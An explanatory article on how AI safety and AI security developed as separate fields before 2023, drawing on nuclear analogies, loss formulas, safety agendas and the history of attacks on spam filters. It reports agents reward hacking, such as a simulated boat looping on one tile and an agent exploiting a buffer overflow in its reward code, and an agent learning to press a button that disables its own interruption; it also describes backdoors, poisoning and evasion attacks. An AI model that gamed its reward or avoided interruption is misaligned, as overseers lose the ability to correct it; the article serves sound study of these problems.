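# AI Safety and AI Security as Separate Research Fields Before 2023, and What Became of the Boundary

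## Accidents and attackers: the older distinction between safety and security

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Before 2023 that harm usually came from accidents and from goals that designers had specified wrongly, and researchers still dispute how far the field extends. AI security is research on protecting AI systems, their data and their behaviour against deliberate attack. Since about 2023 both fields have worked largely on large language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it), and the boundary between the fields has become hard to draw.

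How separate AI safety and AI security were before 2023 is less clear than their names suggest. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a proposal for a common framework, that the two had developed "somewhat separately". Part of the difficulty is that the terms are older than AI research. Engineers had used "safety" and "security" for different jobs for decades, and AI researchers inherited the distinction and its weaknesses.

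### Nuclear power and aviation

In engineering, safety usually means preventing the harm a system might do, mostly by accident, to the people and things around it. Security means protecting the system from people who want to damage, steal or misuse it. A reactor operator does safety work by installing a second cooling pump and security work by posting guards at the fuel store.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear standards, defines both terms in its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022). Nuclear safety means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, which together protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve or target radioactive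 material or the facilities that hold it.

The safety and security vocabularies developed separately. The agency's safety standards grew out of four programmes, for nuclear installations, radiation protection, radioactive waste and transport, each with its own terms. Security guidance began in 1975 with a document on the physical protection of nuclear material. After the agency adopted its first Nuclear Security Plan in 2002, the guidance expanded to cover areas such as computer security and material no longer under regulatory control. The agency published a safety glossary in 2007 but did not combine the safety and security terms in one book until 2022. In the foreword to that book, it concedes that it has yet to reconcile some differences in usage, particularly in security.

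In its entries for both safety and security, the IAEA notes that there is "not an exact distinction" between the two words. It says security generally deals with intentional actions that could cause harm, while safety deals with the harmful consequences of radiation "whatever the cause". Read literally, the note defines security by cause and safety by outcome, so if a saboteur breaks a cooling line and radiation escapes, the event falls under both.

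The distinction that most people repeat is simpler. According to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, a report on a forum at the agency's 63rd General Conference, the IAEA itself said that safety focuses on preventing accidents and security on protection against malicious acts. That is a fair description of each profession's work, but as a definition it doesn't fit sabotage well, because the people downwind need protection from the radiation whether or not anybody released it on purpose.

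Qi and colleagues treat the two criteria separately. They ask what needs protecting (the surroundings from the system, or the system from outsiders) and whether anyone intends harm. By both criteria, a worn pump is a safety problem and a stolen fuel rod is a security problem. The criteria give different answers when an attacker uses a system to hurt bystanders, as a hijacker does with an airliner. Many of the later arguments about AI concern such cases.

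In aviation, safety and security are governed separately. Safety governance consists of technical standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them. Security governance consists of screening passengers and cargo, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting air police on board. Qi and colleagues point out that the two need different expertise, resources and organisations.

Separate safety and security regimes can help or hinder each other. A thick concrete wall holds radiation in and keeps intruders out, but a door locked against intruders may trap workers inside during a fire. At the forum that World Nuclear News covered, the IAEA's deputy director general, Juan Carlos Lentijo, asked for coordination so that actions in one field would not have negative effects on the other.

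Safety knowledge can also be shared more openly than security knowledge. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, it often found safety technology easier to hand over, because explaining its security arrangements could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The design of a better valve can be published without making any valve more likely to fail, whereas a published guard rota could help an attacker.

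Rules against accidents also don't automatically cover attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity as well. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues use the episode to argue that regulators should explicitly name both safety and security as objectives, and it supports them, because a working safety regime still needed a separate instruction about attacks.

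### One word for both

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian does the same with *bezopasnost*. Other examples, listed by Spiekermann, are German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a post by an advocacy group, claims that English is one of the few languages that separate the two at all, but it offers no survey of languages in support. The examples establish only that several large languages have a single everyday word for both.

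Speakers of a language with one word for both safety and security can still distinguish the two by adding a qualifier. Nor is the meaning of such a word simply the two English meanings combined. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison, describes the three terms as "similar-but-different" concepts. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) found that the meanings of both English words also vary considerably with context. This is a practical problem in critical infrastructure, where people from several engineering disciplines have to agree on one risk assessment.

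Qi and colleagues imagine a negotiation in which the United States seeks an international agreement on "AI safety" and counts security as part of it without saying so, while the other side expects the narrower meaning it knows from nuclear talks. The two sides could then sign the same text with different understandings of what it covers.

### Average loss and worst loss

The distinction between safety and security also changes how an engineer measures success, and in machine learning the difference appears in the mathematics.

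Suppose a model receives an input $x$, such as a photograph, for which the correct output is $y$. Write $f_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers (parameters) that training sets, and write $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of case turns up. A developer who worries about accidents will typically solve

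$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

In words: choose the parameters that make the loss as small as possible on average over the cases that occur. A rare case counts for little, because it is rare. A developer who worries about attackers will solve something closer to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\,\right]$$

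Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The goal is to choose parameters that keep the average loss small even when the attacker makes the most damaging change in $S$ to every input. The formula still averages over $D$ because the attacker starts from ordinary inputs. If the attacker could submit any input, a maximum would replace this average too. The set $S$ must be limited because an attacker who could make any change could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

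Setting $S$ is part of writing a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, and what they know and can do. A threat model for an image classifier might describe an attacker who has a full copy of the model, wants any wrong label, and can alter each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes only when a trigger that the attacker chose is present. The worst-loss objective above does not cover poisoning, because it covers only changes to the model's input after training, and a poisoner acts earlier.

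Qi and colleagues describe work on accidents as usually aiming to reduce average loss, and work on security as aiming to reduce worst-case loss. Their standard example of the security approach is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail so that it learns to withstand them.

The gap between the two measures can be enormous. Take a model with a fault that one input in a million triggers, and suppose that ten million people each use it once in the ordinary way. The expected number of failures is

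$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

If users trigger a fault by chance once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures, which may be acceptable, depending on how serious each failure is. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure on every attempt, so a thousand attempts produce a thousand failures. The one-in-a-million rate doesn't apply to the attacker because it measures only how often people hit the trigger by chance.

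A repair can also reduce accidents without stopping an attacker. If the model began with ten such faults, each with its own one-in-a-million trigger, ten million ordinary uses would produce about a hundred failures. If the developer then removed nine of the faults, the expected number would fall to ten, a 90 per cent reduction by the average measure, but an attacker who knew the remaining trigger would still succeed every time.

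Having to find the trigger first does hinder attackers in some settings, but less so when trying inputs is cheap. Random guessing would take a million attempts on average, which would cost a thousand dollars at a tenth of a cent each, and an attacker who can inspect the model will often have a better method. Once the trigger is found, anyone can pass it on for free. With data poisoning, the attacker may not need to search at all, because they planted the trigger themselves.

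Records of past failures are more useful to engineers who work on accidents than to those who defend against attackers. Accident rates tend to stay fairly stable, so a large enough sample gives a usable estimate, though it can miss rare disasters. Attackers, however, change their approach in response to the defence. Researchers who study attacks therefore often reject a defence after a single attack gets past it, while those who study accidents might be satisfied if it lowers the failure rate.

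Neither measure is right for every purpose. The average depends on $D$, and people may use a model in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Researchers call this difference distributional shift, and it can occur without an attacker. Qi and colleagues warn that preparing for the worst case has drawbacks too, because a developer who insists on defences that no determined adversary could bypass may neglect easy safeguards that would have prevented many accidents.

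### Noise, forgery and the wrong message

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which proposes dividing the two fields by intent, introduces the same distinction with a simpler example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and wants him to notice if the noise has changed it. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule, and Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives.

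A toy checksum rule is to add up the digits of a message and keep the last digit of the total. Alice sends 417 with the checksum 2, since 4 + 1 + 7 = 12. If noise turns the message into 419, Bob gets a checksum of 4 and knows that something went wrong. But the rule is public, so when Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, changes the message to 917, she can work out the new checksum, 7, and send that too, and Bob's check passes. Real checksums use better rules and miss far fewer errors, but their rules are just as public, so Eve can do the same with them.

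To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code. This is also a short number attached to the message, but computing it requires a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve can change the message, but she can produce the matching code only by a lucky guess. For a sound 128-bit code, the chance of that is one in about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Lin and colleagues present the authentication code as the remedy for tampering. It evidently catches noise as well, because a garbled message will almost never match its code.

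There are two reasons to doubt that AI works like this, with protection against attackers always including protection against accidents. First, stronger protection can make ordinary performance worse. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive adversarial training may reduce a model's accuracy or fairness on harmless inputs. Second, protection against attackers may not catch a user's own mistake, such as Alice typing the wrong number. If she meant 471 but sent 417, the checksum and the authentication code will both confirm that Bob received exactly what she sent.

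Much of the early work on AI safety dealt with mistakes like Alice's. Its typical setting was reinforcement learning, which means training an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot) by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer writes a rule that sets the reward for what the agent does. If the designer writes the rule carelessly, the agent can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, even when there is no attacker. An expert in forgery would seem to have little to offer on this problem, and an expert in writing reward rules has no obvious advantage against a poisoned dataset.

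That suggests AI may have come to have two fields because they studied different subjects. If so, work called safety should deal with misdirected agents, and work called security with altered inputs or stolen data. Or the fields may have differed in method, with both studying similar failures but one measuring averages and the other looking for the worst case. The split may also have been mainly between groups of researchers who attended different conferences, applied to different funders and did not read each other's work, even where their problems and mathematics overlapped.

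The split in AI may have been one of subject matter, method, people, or some combination of these, and the answer may vary by topic. Robustness, which means maintaining performance under changed or hostile inputs, complicates any simple answer because both fields claimed it. The question therefore has to be settled topic by topic, beginning with what each group said it was studying and what it chose to leave out.

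## What safety researchers said their field was, 2015 to 2022

Between 2015 and 2022, AI safety researchers published several research agendas, papers that list the problems a field should work on and suggest how to start. An agenda is good evidence of where its authors drew the field's limits, because they had to decide what to leave out. It is weaker evidence of what the field was like in practice, because it states intentions and doesn't record who worked with whom or which of the listed problems anybody went on to study.

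### Security as a branch of robust AI

One early safety agenda included security. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in 2015, gave examples of the research that an open letter with over 8,000 signatures had called for. It divided the computer science of "robust" AI into four branches. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that a system which meets them has no unwanted effects. Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control means letting people intervene once the system is running.

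Their example of a validity failure, in which a system fully meets its requirement but the requirement is wrong, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt on the floor and cleans it up.

The agenda's passage on near-term security is mostly about ordinary software security, as computer scientists understood it before machine learning became important. Russell and colleagues discuss bugs such as Heartbleed, which exposed data on many web servers, and suggest using machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware. They don't mention adversarial examples, although research on them had already begun.

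### Accidents in an office

A year later, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley chose a narrower subject, accidents, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that a badly designed AI system may produce. Typically, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. This definition excludes attacks, because an attacker intends the harm.

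Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated each of their five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong in the design | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
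| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Learning by trial includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Use harsh factory-floor cleaners in an office |

The work on side effects shows how little some of this had to do with security. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains far too many breakable things to list. One simple remedy is to penalise change in general. Let $s_0$ be the state of the office at the start and $s_t$ its state at time $t$, let $d$ measure the distance between two states, and let $\lambda$ set the size of the penalty. The robot would then try to maximise

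$$R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward for cleaning. Now suppose an employee moves a chair. The office is further from its starting state, so the robot loses reward until it puts the chair back, and it would do better still by stopping her from moving the chair in the first place. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. That fixes the case of the chair, but "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may do plenty of damage. Expertise in attackers would be of little use here.

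Reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on its stated reward without doing what the designer wanted, is closer to security. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues introduced it with the example of an agent that exploits a classic software vulnerability, a buffer overflow in the program that computes its reward, to give itself an enormous score. They described the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, so the adversary was the system being built rather than an outside attacker. Several of their proposed defences still came from security or resembled its methods. A designer could isolate the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, or plant deliberate weaknesses as trip wires and stop the agent if it exploited one. They also suggested adversarial training for reward functions that are themselves neural networks.

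Safety work on distributional shift overlaps with security mostly in the word "robustness". If the right answer for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, a developer can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ is how often an input $x$ occurs in training and $p^*(x)$ is how often it occurs in use. If 90 per cent of the training rooms have carpets and 10 per cent have tiles, while the new building is half and half, each carpet example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each tile example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Amodei and colleagues warned that the method breaks down unless the two distributions are close. It also works only if $p^*$ stays fixed, which it won't if an attacker changes tactics after each repair.

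"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security near its end as one of several "related problems", along with privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy, and gives each a one-line question. The security question is what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and the abuse question is how to prevent people from using such systems to attack others. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported this work and expected it to intersect with their own. They regarded security as a neighbouring subject, whereas Russell and colleagues had made it one of four branches.

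The taxonomy had gaps even in its coverage of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the taxonomy's problems to real cases and focused on aspects of each case that such frameworks did not adequately address.

### Two scores for one route

The 2016 agenda described experiments that others might run. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of such experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A gridworld is a small board, here at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In several of the environments, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

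Every environment has two scoring rules. The agent learns from the reward function, $R$, and never sees the performance function, $R^*$, which captures what the designers actually want.

In the side-effects environment, a box stands in the agent's way. The agent can push the box but not pull it, and the reward function doesn't depend on the box. On the short route to the goal, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. The performance function equals the reward minus a penalty for leaving the box where the agent can't retrieve it, which is 10 points in a corner or 5 against a continuous wall.

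*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds and gives the scores for both routes. The number of steps follows from the scoring rules, as does the score of an agent that bumps into a wall until time runs out.

| Behaviour | Steps | Visible reward $R$ | Hidden performance $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
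| Push the box sideways | 7 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 |
| Bump into a wall throughout | 100 | −100 | −100 |

An agent that learns from $R$ alone will come to prefer the corner, which earns 45 rather than 43. That choice scores eight points lower on $R^*$, the designers' measure. $R^*$ doesn't measure safety alone, since an agent that harms nothing and achieves nothing (last row) scores far below one that ruins the box. Leike and colleagues accepted this because they wanted $R^*$ to cover everything the designer cares about, including completing the task.

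They used the two functions to define two kinds of problem. If $R$ and $R^*$ differ, the environment poses a specification problem, because the designer has written down the wrong goal. If $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, it poses a robustness problem, because the goal is right but something makes it hard to achieve. The suite has nine environments covering four problems of each kind, with two environments for reward hacking and one for each of the others.

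Leike and colleagues then trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the side-effects world and three other specification environments, both earned high reward but performed badly on the hidden measure. In one of the three, a boat race, the agents moved back and forth over a single tile that gave points instead of completing laps. Leike and colleagues had expected such failures, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding them. They answered the objection that it's unfair to grade an agent on a rule it can't see by arguing that designers will often get the reward wrong in practice, and so need agents that follow its spirit. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of how maximising a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour. It did not measure how often designers of real systems write flawed rewards.

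*AI Safety Gridworlds* also included an environment for adversaries, which it classed under robustness. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, and has to guess which box holds the reward. In one room, a "foe" predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open, so the agent does best by choosing at random. A2C performed almost optimally in all three rooms. The foe is far from a threat model of a real attacker, who might alter the agent's inputs or training data. Still, the paper put an opponent in a test suite for AI safety a year after *Concrete Problems* had left opponents out.

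Leike and colleagues thought specification probably deserved priority over robustness. They argued that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns them more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This view may help explain why the field paid little attention to attackers. But the incentive applies only to problems the agent meets during training, and an attacker may appear afterward. In the lava world, Leike and colleagues moved the edge of a lava lake by one cell after training, and the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points.

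### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers published a scheme dividing the field into three parts. It kept specification and robustness and added assurance. Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, summarised the scheme in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Specification includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Robustness concerns how a system copes with disturbances in its environment, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs.

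The division spread to policy work through *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The series used the same three categories but defined assurance differently, as whether human operators can easily analyse and understand the system, with no mention of control.

The scheme classifies failures whether or not anyone intended them. Fog and a doctored road sign can both disrupt a self-driving car, so both come under robustness, and CSET titled one brief in its safety series *Robustness and Adversarial Examples*. By 2018, the field therefore included attacks that alter a system's inputs, even though "security" was not one of its headings. It is less clear where the scheme places the theft of a model, or a customer's use of a reliable model to hurt somebody.

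### Why robots and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suited the theory that safety researchers already had. Ward describes early work on the safety of very capable AI as dealing with the goals of agents that maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how good they are. A reinforcement learning agent maximises reward in nearly the same way, which let researchers turn philosophical worries into experiments.

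The worry about switching a machine off is an example. Ward quotes Stuart Russell's remark about a robot with orders to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot needs no wish to survive, because being switched off simply lowers its chance of delivering the coffee. One of the gridworlds puts numbers on this. The direct route to the goal takes eight steps and earns 42 points, but it crosses a cell that freezes the agent half the time, and a frozen agent ends the episode with −100. The expected reward is

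$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 42 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-100) = -29$$

A detour over a button that disables the interruption takes twelve steps and guarantees a reward of 38. An agent that maximises expected reward will press the button, and A2C learned to do so. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted for algorithms of its type, so the danger depends on how the agent learns as well as on what it maximises.

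Ward presents reward maximisation as the standard way of building AI. That description fits reinforcement learning well enough, but it fits an image classifier less well, because a classifier labels one picture at a time and can't take actions such as pressing a button. Research on adversarial examples usually targeted classifiers, so the two fields started with different kinds of AI system as well as different causes of harm.

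Amodei and colleagues also gave practical reasons. Reinforcement learning was advancing quickly, and some of the problems they described made sense only for systems that learn by acting. Side effects were more likely in complicated environments, and systems were becoming more autonomous. They thought a program that only gives output to a person, such as a speech recogniser, could usually do only limited harm, while a machine that directly controls an industrial process could do damage that people might be unable to correct.

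Examples with physical robots made these problems easier to understand. A robot breaking a vase or putting a wet mop in a socket is easier to picture than unsafe exploration in a text-processing program. But the robots in these agendas were mostly imaginary, and the experiments ran on simulated boards. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) also used simulation, in a richer environment where agents were graded on both their reward and the side effects they caused. The first agents performed well at their task but caused large side effects.

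Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident covered any machine learning system, although the robot dominated their examples and can make the agenda look narrower than it was. They also discussed misdiagnosis by a medical classifier, overconfident speech recognition and a language model that produces offensive text.

### More than one safety community

Ward's main point was that two separate research communities used the phrase "AI safety". One came from safety engineering, the older discipline of showing that systems such as aircraft, cars and medical devices are acceptably safe. Its members set safety requirements for a system, then use testing, verification and expert judgement to gather evidence that the system meets them. They work on current and near-future technology.

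He called the second community "AI safety/longtermist". It was newer and was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) shows how this group laid out its subject. Its main headings cover understanding AGI, predicting its development, the problems it raises, design ideas for making it safe, and public policy, and none of them is about attackers.

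Ward had worked in a safety engineering programme at York before moving towards the second group, and he wrote to encourage each group to learn from the other. His post is one person's view, but Amodei and colleagues had described a similar division in 2016. They distinguished a "cyber-physical systems" community, which had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system but had done little with modern machine learning, from a "futurist" community, which worked at a more philosophical level. They set their own experimental work apart from both. By 2020 Ward counted their paper, *Concrete Problems*, as a central text of the longtermist community, so to him, at least, experimental and philosophical researchers had come to look like one group.

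Ward includes security researchers in neither of his communities. He ends by listing neighbouring subjects he hadn't covered, including ethics, fairness, bias and privacy, but not security. Part of what separated "AI safety" from other fields was therefore a division within safety itself, and an engineer certifying a braking system could be as far removed from the AGI literature as a malware specialist.

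### A separate report for deliberate harm

Misuse got a separate research agenda in 2018 with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered cases where somebody deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine the security of others. They called AI safety an "adjacent" area of research and distinguished it by intent, since the safety literature dealt with unintended harms and they would deal with deliberate ones.

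The report by Brundage and colleagues combines two problems that *Concrete Problems* had listed separately as abuse and security. Abuse is when an operator misuses an AI that works as the operator wishes, as when a criminal automates fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. Security concerns attackers who use adversarial examples or poisoned data to turn somebody else's AI against its owner. The report groups cases of both by whether they threaten digital, physical or political security, so a deliberately crashed self-driving car and a swarm of hostile drones both fall under physical security.

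Some researchers worked on both subjects. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with four others, were among the 26 authors of the report by Brundage and colleagues. So were researchers from Endgame, a cybersecurity company. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 that brought together experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It urged AI researchers to learn from computer security, for example by adopting red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, and procedures for reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. This overlap doesn't establish that the fields worked together day to day, but it does show that at least some safety researchers left attackers out of their research agendas on accidents to limit the scope of a paper, not because they had never thought about them.

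### Attackers inside safety

The boundary had moved by 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined its subject as machine learning research that makes the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe events. This definition doesn't mention accidents or depend on intent.

Two of the four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also written *Concrete Problems*. A third, Nicholas Carlini, had published attacks on neural networks at a leading security conference. They arranged the field under four headings.

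Robustness covers both adversaries and unusual events, such as stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that research on adversaries focused too much on tiny changes to images. A malware writer, for example, doesn't care whether a malicious program resembles a harmless one, as long as the detector misses it.

Monitoring means finding hazards in a system before or during use. It includes detecting malicious users, checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and looking for abilities its developers didn't know it had. It also includes detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. In one example, a face recognition system that controls entry to a building works normally until someone arrives wearing a particular piece of jewellery, and then lets that person in.

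Alignment covers most of the older agenda, including side effects and flawed objectives. External Safety, the fourth heading, concerns the world around a model. It includes machine learning for cyber defence, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code, and software to help political and military leaders make better forecasts and decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave several reasons for including attackers in safety research. The most direct was that attacks cause harm and defences were struggling to keep up. An insecure computer can also defeat every other precaution, because whoever takes over the software around a model may take over the model. Some models might be too dangerous to let spread, so their owners would have to keep them on secure machines. Machine learning might also make cyberattacks cheaper and more common, so they asked for research on techniques that were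 clearly defensive.

Another of their arguments makes resistance to attack part of alignment itself. Suppose developers can't write down what they want, so they train a neural network to score outcomes, and then train an agent to get high scores from it. Write $u(x)$ for the true value of an outcome $x$ and $\varepsilon(x)$ for the scoring network's error. The agent looks for the outcome that maximises

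$$\hat{u}(x) = u(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

and it can get a high score from a good outcome or from a large error. Imagine a thousand possible plans, of which the network scores 999 about right and wildly overrates one that is worthless. Somebody choosing at random would pick the worthless plan once in a thousand tries, but an agent that finds the highest score will pick it every time. An attacker hunting for an adversarial example does much the same thing, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2016 as one of many possible defences against reward hacking. Five years later it helped to justify a whole branch of the field.

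Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that systems trained to withstand worst-case attacks might cope better with rare accidents. They were right to be tentative, because adversarial training can make a model perform worse on ordinary inputs.

The wider definition makes the field hard to delimit. If better political forecasting counts as machine learning safety, then so, it seems, does any use of machine learning that lowers some risk. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves called that part of their proposal speculative. Their case for adversarial robustness is much stronger because they identify a specific way an alignment method fails without it.

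The lists of neighbouring subjects also changed between the two agendas. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues named policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, and moved security and abuse into the field. That was four authors' decision about what safety should include, and it leaves open whether the security researchers who had been attacking classifiers for years regarded their own work as safety.

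## What security researchers said their field was, 2004 to 2022

Security researchers began attacking learning systems about a decade before the first safety agenda appeared, starting with spam filters. Email providers used trained filters to separate spam from ordinary messages, and spammers earned less when the filters worked. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, lists spam detectors among the first uses of machine learning in computer security, and therefore among the first targets. Spam researchers were studying opponents who were already at work, while safety researchers had to invent an office robot to illustrate their problems.

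### Spam as a game

In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming told a conference at MIT how to beat a spam filter that learns. His method, as described in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), was to train a second filter on the first one's responses and use it to find words that would get a spam message through.

Later that year Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest into mathematics. They studied a simple filter that gives each feature of an email, such as a word, a score for how strongly it suggests spam. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Suppose an email is over the threshold by $g$. The spammer can make various changes, where change $i$ lowers the total by $r_i$ and costs the spammer $c_i$, perhaps because it makes the advertisement harder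 to read. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes $A$ that gets the email through:

$$\min_{A}\; \sum_{i\in A} c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i\in A} r_i \ge g$$

Suppose an email's spam score must fall by 3 to get past a filter. Misspelling the product's name lowers the score by 3 but reduces the email's value to the spammer by 4, since some readers won't recognise the name. Adding an ordinary word lowers the score by 1.5 and the value by 1, so two such words get the email through with a loss of only 2. The spammer will add them if a delivered email is worth 5, but not if it is worth only 1. A designer who can make the same calculation can predict the disguises and build a filter that allows for them. In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues found that such a filter could do far better than an ordinary one. They assumed that each side knew everything about the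 other, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

They also explained that existing methods for handling changing data would not solve the problem, because those methods allowed for drift over time but not for drift that depended on the classifier. That dependence separates an attack from the distributional shift of the safety agendas, in which conditions change for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, as when a cleaning robot encounters a tiled floor.

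*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers and defenders responded to each other. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not detect it. Defenders responded with software that extracted the text and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, similar to the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained new detectors on the images' visual features. Biggio and Roli concluded that designers should simulate attacks before releasing a system instead of waiting for the next trick.

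### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Barreno and colleagues widened the question from spam to machine learning in general, though their running example was software that monitors a computer network for intruders. Their keywords included computer security, intrusion detection and spam filters, and they published at a computer security conference. That description would not have led a reader to the later literature on misdirected agents.

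Their main contribution was a way of sorting attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, whether the attacker wants one particular error or any error, and what the attack violates. For the last, they drew on a standard scheme in computer security, which divides harms into violations of confidentiality (someone learns a secret), integrity (something is no longer what it should be) and availability (people can't use the system). In 2006 they used only integrity and availability. An integrity attack makes the system accept something harmful as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

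*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to the scheme, which brought in confidentiality. Its title became the usual name for the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The best-known attacks fit the completed scheme as follows.

- Evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, violates integrity.
- Poisoning violates integrity if it plants a particular error, such as a backdoor, and availability if it spoils the model for everyone.
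- Model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it, violates the confidentiality of the model.
- Membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, violates the confidentiality of that data.

Spammers usually wanted integrity violations, because they wanted their messages delivered. Huang and colleagues were more interested in availability. They showed that an attacker could fill emails with ordinary words so that SpamBayes, a widely studied filter, would learn to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. A user whose real mail keeps disappearing may turn the filter off and then see all the spam. A dishonest business might use the same attack to stop a competitor from receiving orders. The 2020 survey describes such availability attacks as quite rare in the literature.

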